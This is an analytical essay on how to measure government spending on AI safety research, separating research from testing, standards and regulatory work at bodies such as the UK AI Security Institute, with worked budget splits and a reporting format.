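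The office's parent department does commission studies. One of them, DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), concerns a commitment in the code, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show compliance. The commitment requires a developer to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking its risks. The study's explicit research question is how to interpret this commitment. It uses the usual legal methods of reading the words, their context and their purpose, then compares the results with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist.

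That work counts as R&D only on a generous reading. The researchers applied familiar methods to a new text and produced guidance on how to comply. The comparison with other industries might qualify as social science if it yielded new findings, but it would still be governance research, which the Singapore Consensus excludes from technical safety research.

In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with separate lots for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. A contractor who devises a new way to measure one of these dangers is doing safety research, at least on the broad view, but would be doing assurance when the office later used the test to decide whether a developer had broken the law. The contract value alone doesn't show how much of the money goes to each.

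### Publicly funded testing facilities

The EU also pays for places where companies can try out AI products. In 2023 the Commission, member states and 128 partners launched a €220 million investment in four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. A firm with a new weeding robot, for example, can test it in a real field before selling it.

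The main purpose of these facilities is to help European companies get products to market, although they superficially resemble safety institutes. If the robot's designers are still changing it in response to the trials, the trials are part of the firm's experimental development. The facility itself mostly supplies a technical service, which the OECD excludes from government R&D. It might also do research, for instance by developing a new way to test robots near people. The investment averages €44 million a year over five years, so counting all of it as "AI safety research" would be a large error.

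The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also provides for testing centres that serve the authorities. An earlier EU regulation on product checks gives such centres three tasks: testing products at the authorities' request, giving technical or scientific advice, and developing new methods of analysis. The product testing is regulatory assurance. The advice supports regulation and would normally fall outside R&D. Only the development of new methods clearly belongs in a research total, and analysts could estimate that share with much less guesswork if a centre kept separate accounts for its three tasks.

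### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord each company should have controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

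The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

These audits are regulatory assurance, even though no regulator carries them out, because they are meant to check whether a company's controls work as it promised. They are not public spending, because a company's payment to an auditor doesn't change the government's research or oversight budget. Any public cost comes from the time officials spend on the accord. ABC News reported that as of early November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

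Most of the auditors' fees would not count as the companies' own R&D either. According to NCSES, the American survey of business R&D excludes routine product testing and technical services unless they are an integral part of an R&D project. An auditor might still have to invent something, such as a way to tell whether a company's monitoring would catch an agent that hides its actions, but that would be private research. Under American accounting rules, a firm that does contract research for a client treats the cost as part of the contract, not as its own R&D, which reduces the risk that both parties will claim it.

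How much new thinking an audit involves will depend on whom the companies hire and what they ask for. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of service and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the omission. She also describes a new product that combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Designing those tests may have been research, but running them will be routine by the third or fourth quarter.

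### Nuclear power, medicines and cars

Older safety regulators have had this mixture for decades. The closest precedent is probably the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished it, gave reactor development to another agency, and created the NRC. The new regulator had its own Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which could carry out or commission whatever research the NRC needed for licensing.

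Some of that research was much larger in scale than any inspection. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the commission paid for experiments in Idaho in which engineers deliberately let a small reactor lose its coolant, to test whether the emergency systems and the computer models of an accident were reliable. The experiments met all of the OECD's criteria for research, and their sole purpose was to support regulation.

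Federal statistics classify spending by activity rather than by agency. Bodies that conduct R&D report it to an annual survey by NCSES. Under the White House budget rules, agencies generally classify routine testing and monitoring as "non-investment activities" rather than R&D. Suppose a nuclear regulator spends $900 million a year, including $60 million on research and its management. It should report only the $60 million as R&D, because the other $840 million pays for reviewing licences, inspecting plants and enforcing the rules.

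The American regulator recovers most of its budget from fees it charges the companies it licenses, so taxpayers fund only a small part of its spending. If a future AI regulator did the same, its research would appear in a government agency's accounts even though developers had largely paid for it. That research should be counted in a total of what public bodies spend, but not in a total of what taxpayers contribute.

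Clinical trials count as R&D, but the Food and Drug Administration's review of their results to decide whether to approve a drug does not. The reviewers are applying a legal standard to one application, even though this may require more expertise than running the trial did. The agency also has a National Center for Toxicological Research, where scientists study how chemicals cause harm. An official R&D total should include that centre's research and leave out the work of the reviewers and factory inspectors.

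Applied to AI, this precedent doesn't fully support either side. A regulator who reads a developer's safety documents resembles the drug reviewer, so that work shouldn't count, while AISI's work on designing a new cyber range resembles the toxicology centre's and should. Pre-deployment testing has no exact counterpart in medicine, because with AI the government runs some of the tests itself.

Road safety comes closer in that respect, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both runs its own crash tests and sets national standards, according to ABC News. Each of its activities can be classified separately, without labelling the whole agency as research or enforcement. Building a more lifelike crash-test dummy, or finding out why a certain kind of collision injures people, is R&D, but writing the resulting rule and checking that manufacturers obey it are not.

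### Should any regulatory work count?

The case for excluding all standards and assurance work is that, to regulate AI, a government would have to examine documents, question companies and punish those that break the rules even if it had no interest in research. If the EU doubled the AI Office's enforcement staff, developers might behave better, but it would be odd to report that European safety research had grown.

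Excluding all regulatory work also has a practical advantage. If some of it counts, every agency has a reason to describe its work as research, and few outsiders know enough to object.

Supporters of counting some of this work reply that regulators fund studies nobody else has much reason to pay for. A reactor manufacturer gains little from an expensive experiment that might prove its safety systems inadequate, and a university couldn't afford one. Similarly, an AI developer may not want to publish the best method for showing that its own safeguards fail. Regulators can also obtain information that researchers can't get just by asking. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which could find patterns in those reports that no single company would see.

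The second view is right about the studies but only partly right about the information. Collecting incident reports is supervision, and the law would require it even if no scientist ever used them. Only the time analysts later spend studying the reports should count as research, as with routine test scores. The cost of collection could be listed separately, as in Canada's statistics.

The right test is whether the work would have happened without a wish to learn something. The argument for a blanket exclusion applies this test to whole organisations, but it is better applied to each piece of work. The Idaho experiments would not have happened without that wish, whereas an annual plant inspection would. Excluding both because a regulator paid for them would leave out some of the best safety research that governments have funded.

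### When one team does both

Splitting a budget is fairly easy when research and inspection have separate offices, but the American testing center isn't organised that way. NIST's list of the center's updates includes assessments of Chinese models, draft guidelines, a report on statistical methods, an agreement to help with federal purchasing and a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. The same people probably worked on many of these.

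When staff do both research and assurance, the usual answer is to divide their time between the two. If a team costs $3 million a year and spends four months developing a new test, then eight months using it to check whether products meet the government's purchasing rules, about $1 million of the cost is R&D. Rent, computer support and management should be split in the same proportion, so if they come to another $600,000, $200,000 of that is also R&D. If the team discovers during a check that the test gives the wrong answer and spends three weeks finding out why, those three weeks count as R&D too.

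When one test run serves both purposes, as in AISI's study of the lag between open and closed models, its cost should be counted under the purpose it was ordered for. Somebody has to record that purpose at the time, because after a year or two people will tend to remember the work as research.

Governments could avoid much of this by separating the teams, as Congress did for nuclear power. That would make the accounts clearer but might make the research worse. AI 800-2 drew on what the center had learned from testing real models, and a research office that never had to test models to a deadline might not know which of its methods were useful.

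## How have analysts counted these budgets?

Most analysts either count an AI safety institute's whole budget or leave the institute out, and few explain why. Some count only research grants. One think tank has divided the American center's budget by task, but it used a proposed budget rather than the center's actual funding.

Few of these analysts set out to measure research spending. Some wanted to show that an institute was small, and others wanted to help people find funding. Many of the errors appear only when someone adds their figures to a total.

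### Whole budgets

In 2024 CFG, then the International Center for Future Generations, compared the new institutes in a table that sets each one's funds beside its roles. The table lists R&D, standard setting and international coordination for the British and American institutes, and regulation instead of R&D for the EU AI Office. CFG gives one sum for each body and doesn't divide it between the roles. It doesn't explain why, but it had little need for a breakdown because it was interested in how funding would affect each institute's influence and ability to hire. A reader who sees the British institute's £100 million in the same row as "R&D" could mistake it for a research budget, although the money had to cover all three roles.

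CFG also describes the £100 million in two ways. In its key findings, Britain leads with "£100 million secured until 2030". Further down, CFG calls the £100 million an initial investment and says the government has separately promised to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. The first description would give Britain less than £17 million a year for six years. The second fits later funding much better, since AISI's allocation for 2025/26 alone was £66 million.

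Some of the £100 million may not have been for safety, because the government announced it for the earlier taskforce, which also had other jobs. The EU's €46.5 million came out of existing budgets, so an analyst who adds it to a total that already includes those budgets will count it twice.

Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024) converts CFG's figures into dollars and ranks the United States last, behind the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore. The title describes a comparison of spending on AI safety, but the ranking uses only institutes' whole budgets. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, gives no reason for counting all of an institute's money or for leaving out what governments spend on safety elsewhere. The ranking thus omits the $20 million that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had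 announced for AI safety grants over 2023 and 2024. A private foundation supplied a quarter of that, but the remaining $15 million was still more than the $10 million listed for the United States.

The group comes close to giving a reason when it describes safety evaluation as a very young field that the American institute is supposed to advance. That is a good argument for counting evaluation science, but not for counting routine tests or the work of sending staff to standards meetings.

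The ranking also compares amounts that cover different periods. The American $10 million was the maximum for a single year, while Canada's C$50 million covered five years and Singapore's money was a setup grant from 2022. Canada's commitment averages C$10 million a year, which is less than US$10 million. The Center for AI Policy conceded that annual figures would lift the United States to "middling at best". It had to guess how long the EU's setup money would last, and its assumption of five years gives €9.3 million a year, about level with the American institute. If the AI Office spent the money in two years, the figure would be more than €23 million a year.

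Journalists have made a simpler comparison between Britain and America. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the British institute, AISI, £100 million in public funding and "around 10 times the budget" of its American counterpart. This compares an initial investment, with no stated period, to a yearly budget. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026 is more careful, comparing annual budgets for both. It puts the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. That fits AISI's planned £60 million at about $1.33 to the pound. The figure evidently leaves out the Treasury's extra £120 million, which is sensible while that money has no schedule.

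Neither story explains why it uses whole budgets, and a comparison of size doesn't need an explanation. The American center's budget goes from a tenth of AISI's in the earlier comparison to an eighth in the later one. At least some of that change probably comes from the switch to an annual British figure, so the center may not have been catching up as much as the two ratios suggest.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers the best argument for counting whole budgets, though it doesn't total any itself. It calls the institutes "publicly funded research institutions" and lists their functions as research, testing and guidance. It cites Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, who said that these functions should reinforce one another. Testing a company's model shows researchers which methods fail, and better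 methods improve the guidance. On this view, testing belongs in the total because it is part of what makes the research possible.

Kelly is probably right about how the work fits together, but that doesn't make all of it research. Patient care at a teaching hospital also gives researchers questions to study, yet nobody counts the cost of nursing as medical research. CSIS itself hopes the institutes will become more like the American road safety agency, with its crash tests and star ratings. An institute that succeeded at that would do more routine testing every year, and "research institution" would describe it less accurately.

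Anyone who relies on the label and counts the AI Security Institute's whole budget as "research" also counts its briefings to policymakers as research, probably without meaning to.

### Totals that leave the institutes out

Other analysts exclude the institutes, sometimes apparently by accident. A clear example, though now dated, is an independent overview of AI safety funding last updated in January 2025. It was meant to measure funding for research that reduces the risks of advanced AI. Its main chart adds up grants from large charitable funds, and further estimates cover companies, universities and smaller donors.

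The overview does mention the British government's £100 million taskforce, but leaves it out of the summary of annual funding without giving a reason. The same summary includes the NSF's grants, so it doesn't exclude all government money. The overview describes the taskforce's job as communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, and the taskforce may have been left out because none of these is research. By the time of the last update, however, that description was badly out of date. The taskforce had become an institute that had tested 16 models, according to TIME.

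Readers of the overview disagreed about how to count the taskforce. One drew up a table for 2024 that totalled $189 million, including $20 million for the taskforce, and noted that nobody knew how many years the £100 million covered. The author's later table for 2024 left out the taskforce and came to $111.2 million. The taskforce explains only about a quarter of the difference, because the reader had also entered larger sums for some charities and $30 million for AI companies.

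Another reader argued that AI safety is a branch of R&D and excluded the taskforce as policy development. This is a real reason for exclusion, which most of the published totals lack. But it classifies a mixed organisation by only one of its jobs, which is also the mistake in calling all its work research.

The author's total for 2024 may also count some money twice. It includes $10 million from the NSF programme and $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, the private foundation that helped to pay for that programme. The $63.6 million may include Open Philanthropy's contribution to the programme, which is already part of the $10 million.

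Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimates in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that charitable funding to limit climate change was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the charitable funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies about $450 million to $750 million for AI. The foundation says openly that its estimate covers only philanthropy. It therefore excludes government budgets, and it would be a mistake to quote the figure as the world's spending on AI safety.

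A total limited to philanthropy can also count only part of a single line of work. Coefficient Giving funded the creation of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that testers now use on models before release. It also supported Redwood Research, a nonprofit that pioneered research on controlling misaligned systems, and AISI now studies this too. The philanthropic total includes the grant for inventing a hacking test but not the cost of a similar test that AISI's staff invent. The total also falls if researchers move from a nonprofit to AISI and continue the same project.

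A 2026 digest of AI safety funders leaves out governments without comment. The 11 grantmakers it lists range from Coefficient Giving, which made about $400 million of grants in 2025, to funds that give a few million dollars a year. It is mainly for people seeking or hoping to give money, so excluding AISI's in-house budget makes sense. It is harder to see why the digest omits AISI's grants to outside teams, which researchers seeking funding would presumably want to know about.

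In the *State of AI Report 2025*, Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, counted what organisations spend instead of what funders give. It put the 2025 spending of "all 11 major US safety orgs" at $133 million, less than the leading AI companies spend in a day. The total excludes AISI because it is British, though its allocation for that year equalled more than half the total. The headline doesn't name the 11 organisations, so someone who reads only the headline can't tell whether they include the American government's center.

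### Grants only

Counting only grants avoids having to classify an institute's in-house work, but the grants themselves still need careful classification. *Trust Issues*, an older study by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimated how much of the NSF's AI funding went to "trustworthy AI" between 2018 and 2022. It included research on making systems robust, interpretable, fair and respectful of privacy, so it measured something broader than protection against severe risks.

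The researchers searched the awards of the NSF's computer science directorate for words such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 grants a year. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of 100 from each year, removed grants that were not about AI, and assigned each remaining grant a main aim. Projects whose main aim was trustworthy AI received about 10 to 15 per cent of the AI money. Including projects with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the share to roughly 18 per cent. The researchers warned that these were rough estimates that depended on their own judgment.

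Counting by programme name would have given a very different answer. The NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI came to around $20 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of the nearly $800 million for AI research. The two shares aren't quite comparable, since one covers the whole NSF and the other a single directorate. But most of the relevant work was evidently in grants with more general titles, so counting by name can understate research as well as overstate it.

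FAS chose the directorate because it was the NSF's main funder of AI research and a narrow scope kept the work manageable. That scope excluded testing by NIST. The method could work for a testing body only if that body published each project's description and cost, as the NSF does for its awards.

A grants-only count leaves out most of what AISI does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose secretariat includes AISI staff, cites the institute's seed grants of up to £4 million when it describes funding for society's resilience to AI, which is reasonable in a passage about support for outside projects. Treating those grants as AISI's whole contribution to research would leave out the five months of work that went into the Zero Energy cyber range.

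### Dividing a budget by task

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that wants the American center to have more money. In 2026 it estimated what the center, then called CAISI, would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It put the existing budget at about $15 million, $5 million more than the figure in the Associated Press story. The difference is one year's share of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a separate source of federal money.

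Unusually, IFP explains why it included the loan. The loan was for a narrower purpose than the center's present mission, but the work it pays for matches the center's tasks. Including it is fair when measuring what the center can do in a year. Over a longer period it could mislead, because if the center repays the loan from later budgets, a total that includes both the loan and those budgets will count the same money twice.

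IFP estimated that a fully equipped center would cost $84 million a year. Developing evaluations and standards would take $24.6 million of that, and monitoring AI and running evaluations another $13.7 million. Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry would cost $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. Most of the remaining $32 million or so would go to support staff, computing power, outside contracts and overhead.

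The $24.6 million and the $13.7 million don't divide neatly into research and routine testing, and IFP doesn't claim they do. The $24.6 million includes standards for secure data centres and for responding to incidents, and much of that work would be drafting rather than research. The $13.7 million includes some work that would count as R&D, since it covers experiments to find the setup that brings out a model's full abilities and checks on whether a model failed because the question was faulty.

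The plan also depends on IFP's expectation that new tests would last for many years before they needed major changes, so that engineers could move from building tests to running them. In cyber security, at least, tests have been becoming outdated much faster. If that continues, the center will have to keep paying people to design tests, and will spend more of its budget on research than the plan implies.

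One of IFP's comparisons with Britain looks wrong, or at least needs explaining. IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its center if the center received the same share of government spending as AISI does in Britain. American federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so a British budget of about $80 million would equal a little over $300 million in the United States. IFP may have used a larger figure for AISI or a narrower measure of British spending.

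The table groups the estimates by how they treat testing bodies.

| Estimate | What it claims to measure | Treatment of testing bodies | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Each institute's funds and roles | Whole budget | None |
| Center for AI Policy | Governments' commitments to AI safety | Whole budget | None |
| TIME | The British institute's size relative to the American one | Whole budget, with an initial investment set against a yearly sum | None |
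| ABC News (Associated Press) | The American center's size relative to the British one | Whole budget, yearly on both sides | None |
| FAS | Share of NSF grants for AI that support trustworthy AI | Grants only; NIST is outside the study | Focus on the NSF's main funder of AI research |
| IFP | What the American center has and needs | Whole current budget; proposed budget divided by task | Includes a loan because it pays for matching work |
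| Independent overview, January 2025 | Funding for research on risks from advanced AI | Excluded, though NSF grants are in | None |
| Coefficient Giving | Charitable funding for AI safety and security | Excluded | Covers philanthropy only |
| Digest of funders, 2026 | Grantmakers' giving to AI safety | Excluded, including AISI's grants | None |
| Air Street Press | Spending by 11 American safety organisations | AISI excluded; American center unclear | Covers the United States only |

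## How much does the choice change the totals?

Counting AISI's whole budget, rather than only its work on making models safer, could plausibly make its contribution to a spending total two to four times as large. The factor is uncertain because AISI's descriptions of its grants and research teams don't show how much it spends on each activity in a year. The known figures are still enough to work out which comparisons depend on the counting rule.

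If B is an institute's budget for one year, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of it that go to the activities a rule includes, the amount counted is

C = B × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

If an institute spends 10 per cent of a £50 million budget on grants and 20 per cent on its own safety research, it would add £15 million to the total under a rule that counts only those two activities. Each share should include its part of rent, management and computing costs.

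Three rules cover most positions in the dispute. The narrow rule includes grants to outside researchers and in-house research on making models safer. The broad rule adds evaluation science, including measurement research for future standards. The whole-budget rule also includes established tests, the drafting of standards, advice to ministers and anything else the institute does.

### AISI's grants

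The headline sums for grants are a poor guide to what AISI pays in a year, even though grants should be the easiest activity to price because each has a recipient and a maximum value.

AISI's first programme funded research on "systemic" safety, meaning the protection of hospitals, banks and other systems that use AI. In May 2024 the government offered up to £8.5 million for it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The first phase was worth £4 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, with the rest to follow in later phases. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winning projects, which received up to £200,000 each for about a year's work.

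The grant period began on 5 February 2025 under the AI Safety Institute's call for applications. If the projects received the full £4 million and spent it evenly over 12 months, about £0.6 million fell in the 2024/25 financial year and £3.4 million in 2025/26.

Not all of these projects would make a model safer. A University of Oxford team studied the safety of AI agents that operate computers, which fits the narrow rule well. Ulster University's project on AI agents in judicial decisions fits it less well, though it may still help society cope with AI. A strict analyst would judge each award separately, but the choice affects at most £4 million, so it is reasonable to count them all.

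The second programme, the Challenge Fund, was worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It opened in March 2025, closed that August and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project (Contracts Finder, 2025). The full sum would pay for 25 to 100 projects. AISI wanted new evaluations as well as remedies, so some of this money belongs under evaluation science.

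According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, AISI normally pays these grants monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on agreed milestones. If a ten-month project worth £200,000 had started on 1 December 2025, its researchers would have received about £60,000 by the end of the financial year in March.

The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, so it fits the narrow rule almost by definition. The UK government launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026 new partners brought the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI announced the first 60 grants that month (the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). If all the money went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000.

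AISI has described the £27 million both as money "available" and as money it awarded in the first round. Partners contributed part of the total, and some of it may not be cash. The partners include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, two British research funders, Microsoft and several charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the support would include computing power from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and venture capital for commercial projects. Subtracting OpenAI's contribution and a Canadian one of about £0.5 million leaves roughly £21 million. AISI's own share is smaller still if any other partner contributed money.

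The fund's £27 million is also a poor basis for forecasting later spending. AISI said in February that applications for another round would open in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

The headline figures for the three programmes add up to £40.5 million. Removing the later systemic phases and the two known partner contributions leaves about £30 million. AISI's payments cover at least three financial years, so they average £10 million a year at most, or one-sixth of a £60 million annual budget. Comparing the headline total with a single year's budget would put the share at about two-thirds.

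### The rest of the budget

Even less information is available about in-house work. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives seven examples of research areas but no staff numbers for each. Alignment and control are mainly about making models safer, while cyber misuse, autonomy and human influence are mainly about measuring dangers. Work on safeguards does both, and societal resilience concerns the world around the model.

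If all seven teams were the same size, the narrow rule would include two-sevenths to four-sevenths of the research staff (29 to 57 per cent). There is no reason to think the teams are equal, and AISI also employs people in policy, operations and strategy, so this range is only a guess.

Some staff time falls between grants and in-house research. AISI's researchers help applicants shape their Alignment Project proposals, then advise them during the research. Time they spend solving a research problem with a grantee should count as in-house research.

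AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. If AISI doesn't pay for that access, even the whole-budget rule understates the cost of its work. Adding the full £1.5 billion would overstate the cost by far more, since AISI uses only part of the capacity.

For 2026/27, DSIT (2025) planned a budget of £60 million for AISI. A strict lower bound for the narrow total is close to zero, because it isn't clear which year's budget pays for which grants or how much of AISI's own research is directed at remedies. The upper bound is a little under £60 million, because AISI certainly spends something on tests and advice. The broad total has the same bounds. Only the whole-budget rule gives a single number, which may be part of its appeal.

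Bounds that wide are of little use to a funder, so the table below shows two assumed splits as illustrations, not estimates. Both assume that AISI contributes £15 million to the Alignment Project over three years and pays the Challenge Fund's £5 million over two, for a total of £7.5 million a year in grants.

| Activity | Testing-heavy split | Research-heavy split |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | £7.5m | £7.5m |
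| In-house research on making models safer | £6m | £18m |
| Evaluation science | £12m | £18m |
| Running established tests | £21m | £7.5m |
| Drafting and agreeing standards | £4.5m | £3m |
| Advice and other work | £9m | £6m |
| Total under the narrow rule | £13.5m (22.5%) | £25.5m (42.5%) |
| Total under the broad rule | £25.5m (42.5%) | £43.5m (72.5%) |
| Total under the whole-budget rule | £60m | £60m |

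The broad total for an institute that mostly runs tests and the narrow total for one that mostly does research are both £25.5 million. A reader who sees "£25.5 million for AI safety research" without the counting rule can't tell which kind of institute it describes.

In the Zero Energy evaluation, design probably cost far more than the trials. This supports the research-heavy split, but a single flagship project is weak evidence about a whole institute.

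The effect on a total for the whole field depends on what else that total includes. An independent overview's total for research funding in 2024 was $111.2 million, excluding AISI. Adding AISI's whole budget of £60 million (about $80 million) would increase that by 72 per cent, while adding the testing-heavy narrow total instead would increase it by 16 per cent. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies a larger base of $450 million to $750 million in charitable funding. AISI's whole budget would increase that by 11 to 18 per cent, and the narrow total by 2 to 4 per cent. These percentages indicate only scale because the figures come from different years.

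### When does AISI pass the American figures?

The conversion to $80 million uses a rate of $1.34 to the pound, which matches Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American figures for fiscal 2026 are the center's maximum of $10 million and NIST's $55 million for AI. The share of AISI's budget that has to count before AISI passes each figure is

- for the center: 10 ÷ 80.4 = 12.4 per cent, or about £7.5 million;
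- for NIST: 55 ÷ 80.4 = 68.4 per cent, or about £41 million.

AISI's total exceeds the center's maximum even under the narrow rule in both illustrations, and the assumed grants alone would just about match that maximum. Of the four narrow and broad totals in the table, only the research-heavy broad total exceeds the NIST figure.

The extra £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 would lower both thresholds. If AISI received it evenly over three years, its annual budget would be £100 million, or $134 million. AISI would then pass the center if 7.5 per cent of its budget were counted, and NIST if 41 per cent were.

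Both comparisons set part of AISI's budget against the whole of an American one, so neither is like for like. If half of the center's work met the chosen rule, $5 million of its budget would count, and AISI would exceed that if just over 6 per cent of its own budget counted. In general, AISI has the larger total as long as the share of its budget that counts is more than about an eighth of the center's share, and it is hard to think of a realistic split where that would not be true.

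Different assumptions can easily reverse the comparison with NIST. In the testing-heavy illustration, AISI's broad total is about $34 million, well short of NIST's $55 million. But some of NIST's money may also fall outside the broad rule. If only half of the $55 million met it, NIST's total would be $27.5 million, less than AISI's.

Even when the same rule is applied to both countries, NIST's figure has a wider scope than AISI's. To align them, an analyst could add AI research from Britain's National Measurement System or restrict the American figure to safety work. The budget years also differ, as America's fiscal 2026 and Britain's 2026/27 share only six months.

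### The same grant in two budgets

Shared funds make it easy to count money twice. The Government of Canada (2025) announced that its AI safety institute would give C$1 million to the British-led Alignment Project through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects joined the fund in February 2026 and were also part of the Canadian institute's own research programme.

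That C$1 million is part of Britain's £27 million. It also appears to come out of the C$27 million that Canada gave CIFAR for the research programme. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the C$27 million alongside an earlier C$50 million investment in AI safety. If the C$27 million came from the C$50 million, as seems likely, an analyst who adds all three announcements will count the C$1 million three times and the rest of CIFAR's money twice. The Canadian institute is also called CAISI, the American center's old name, so an analyst who searches carelessly could count Canadian money as American.

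OpenAI's contribution changes the total more. Suppose an analyst lists £27 million for the Alignment Project under AISI, then enters OpenAI's £5.6 million under companies and Canada's £0.5 million under Canada. The total is then £33.1 million for a £27 million fund, which is 23 per cent too high. Listing the contributions from Microsoft, the charities and the British research funders separately as well would inflate the total further.

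Counting money either at its source or where researchers spend it avoids double counting. A total by funder should list only AISI's own contribution to the project under AISI, and each partner's contribution under that partner. A total by performer should list the grants under the universities and nonprofits that do the research, and only in-house work under AISI.

Mixing the two methods can double-count spending even within one government. The science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, shares one of the 20 systemic grants, for a project on AI in hazardous industries. Adding AISI's whole budget to the science centre's total research spending would count that grant twice.

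Repeated announcements can also lead to double counting. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes £27 million that "will now be made available". Someone who reads that as new money and adds it to the £15 million from the launch will get £42 million.

### A multi-year award in one year

An analyst can also assign the right total to the wrong years. Brooks reports that each of the four Canadian projects can receive up to C$165,000 a year. At the maximum rate, they would together use C$660,000 a year, so C$1 million would last about 18 months. At least some of the awards therefore probably run for more than a year.

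Suppose researchers spend the whole £27 million evenly over the two years from April 2026. The right entries would be nothing for 2025/26 and £13.5 million for each of the next two years. An analyst who enters the whole award in February 2026, when AISI announced it, will show £27 million in 2025/26 and nothing in the two years when researchers spend the money.

The mistake would also make AISI look much more like a grant-maker in 2025/26 than it was, because £27 million is 39 per cent of its revised £69 million budget.

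### A format for reporting

A table that lists each activity separately, with the rule beside every total, can prevent most of these errors. The example below uses AISI's 2026/27 budget, with ranges from the two illustrative splits where no better figure is available.

| Line | Rule to state beside it | AISI, 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grants | The institute's own money, in the year it pays | Unknown |
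| 2. In-house research on making models safer | Staff time and a share of overheads | Unknown |
| Narrow total | Lines 1 and 2 | £13.5m–£25.5m (illustration) |
| 3. Evaluation science | New or improved tests, and research into whether tests work | Unknown |
| Broad total | Lines 1 to 3 | £25.5m–£43.5m (illustration) |
| 4. Established tests | Runs ordered only to score or check a model | Unknown |
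| 5. Standards | Drafting, negotiation and upkeep | Unknown |
| 6. Advice, assurance and other work | Everything not in lines 1 to 5 | Unknown |
| Whole budget | Lines 1 to 6 | £60m (planned) |
| Partners' money, outside the totals | Named funder and full value of the award | £5.6m from OpenAI and C$1m from Canada over the life of the Alignment Project; others unknown |
| Unscheduled commitments, outside the totals | Announced sum, with no annual value | £120m |

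"Unknown" is better than zero here because the next analyst would treat a zero as a measured figure. AISI could replace most of the unknowns without publishing anything sensitive, by releasing only the grants it paid in the year and a rough split of staff time across the other five lines.
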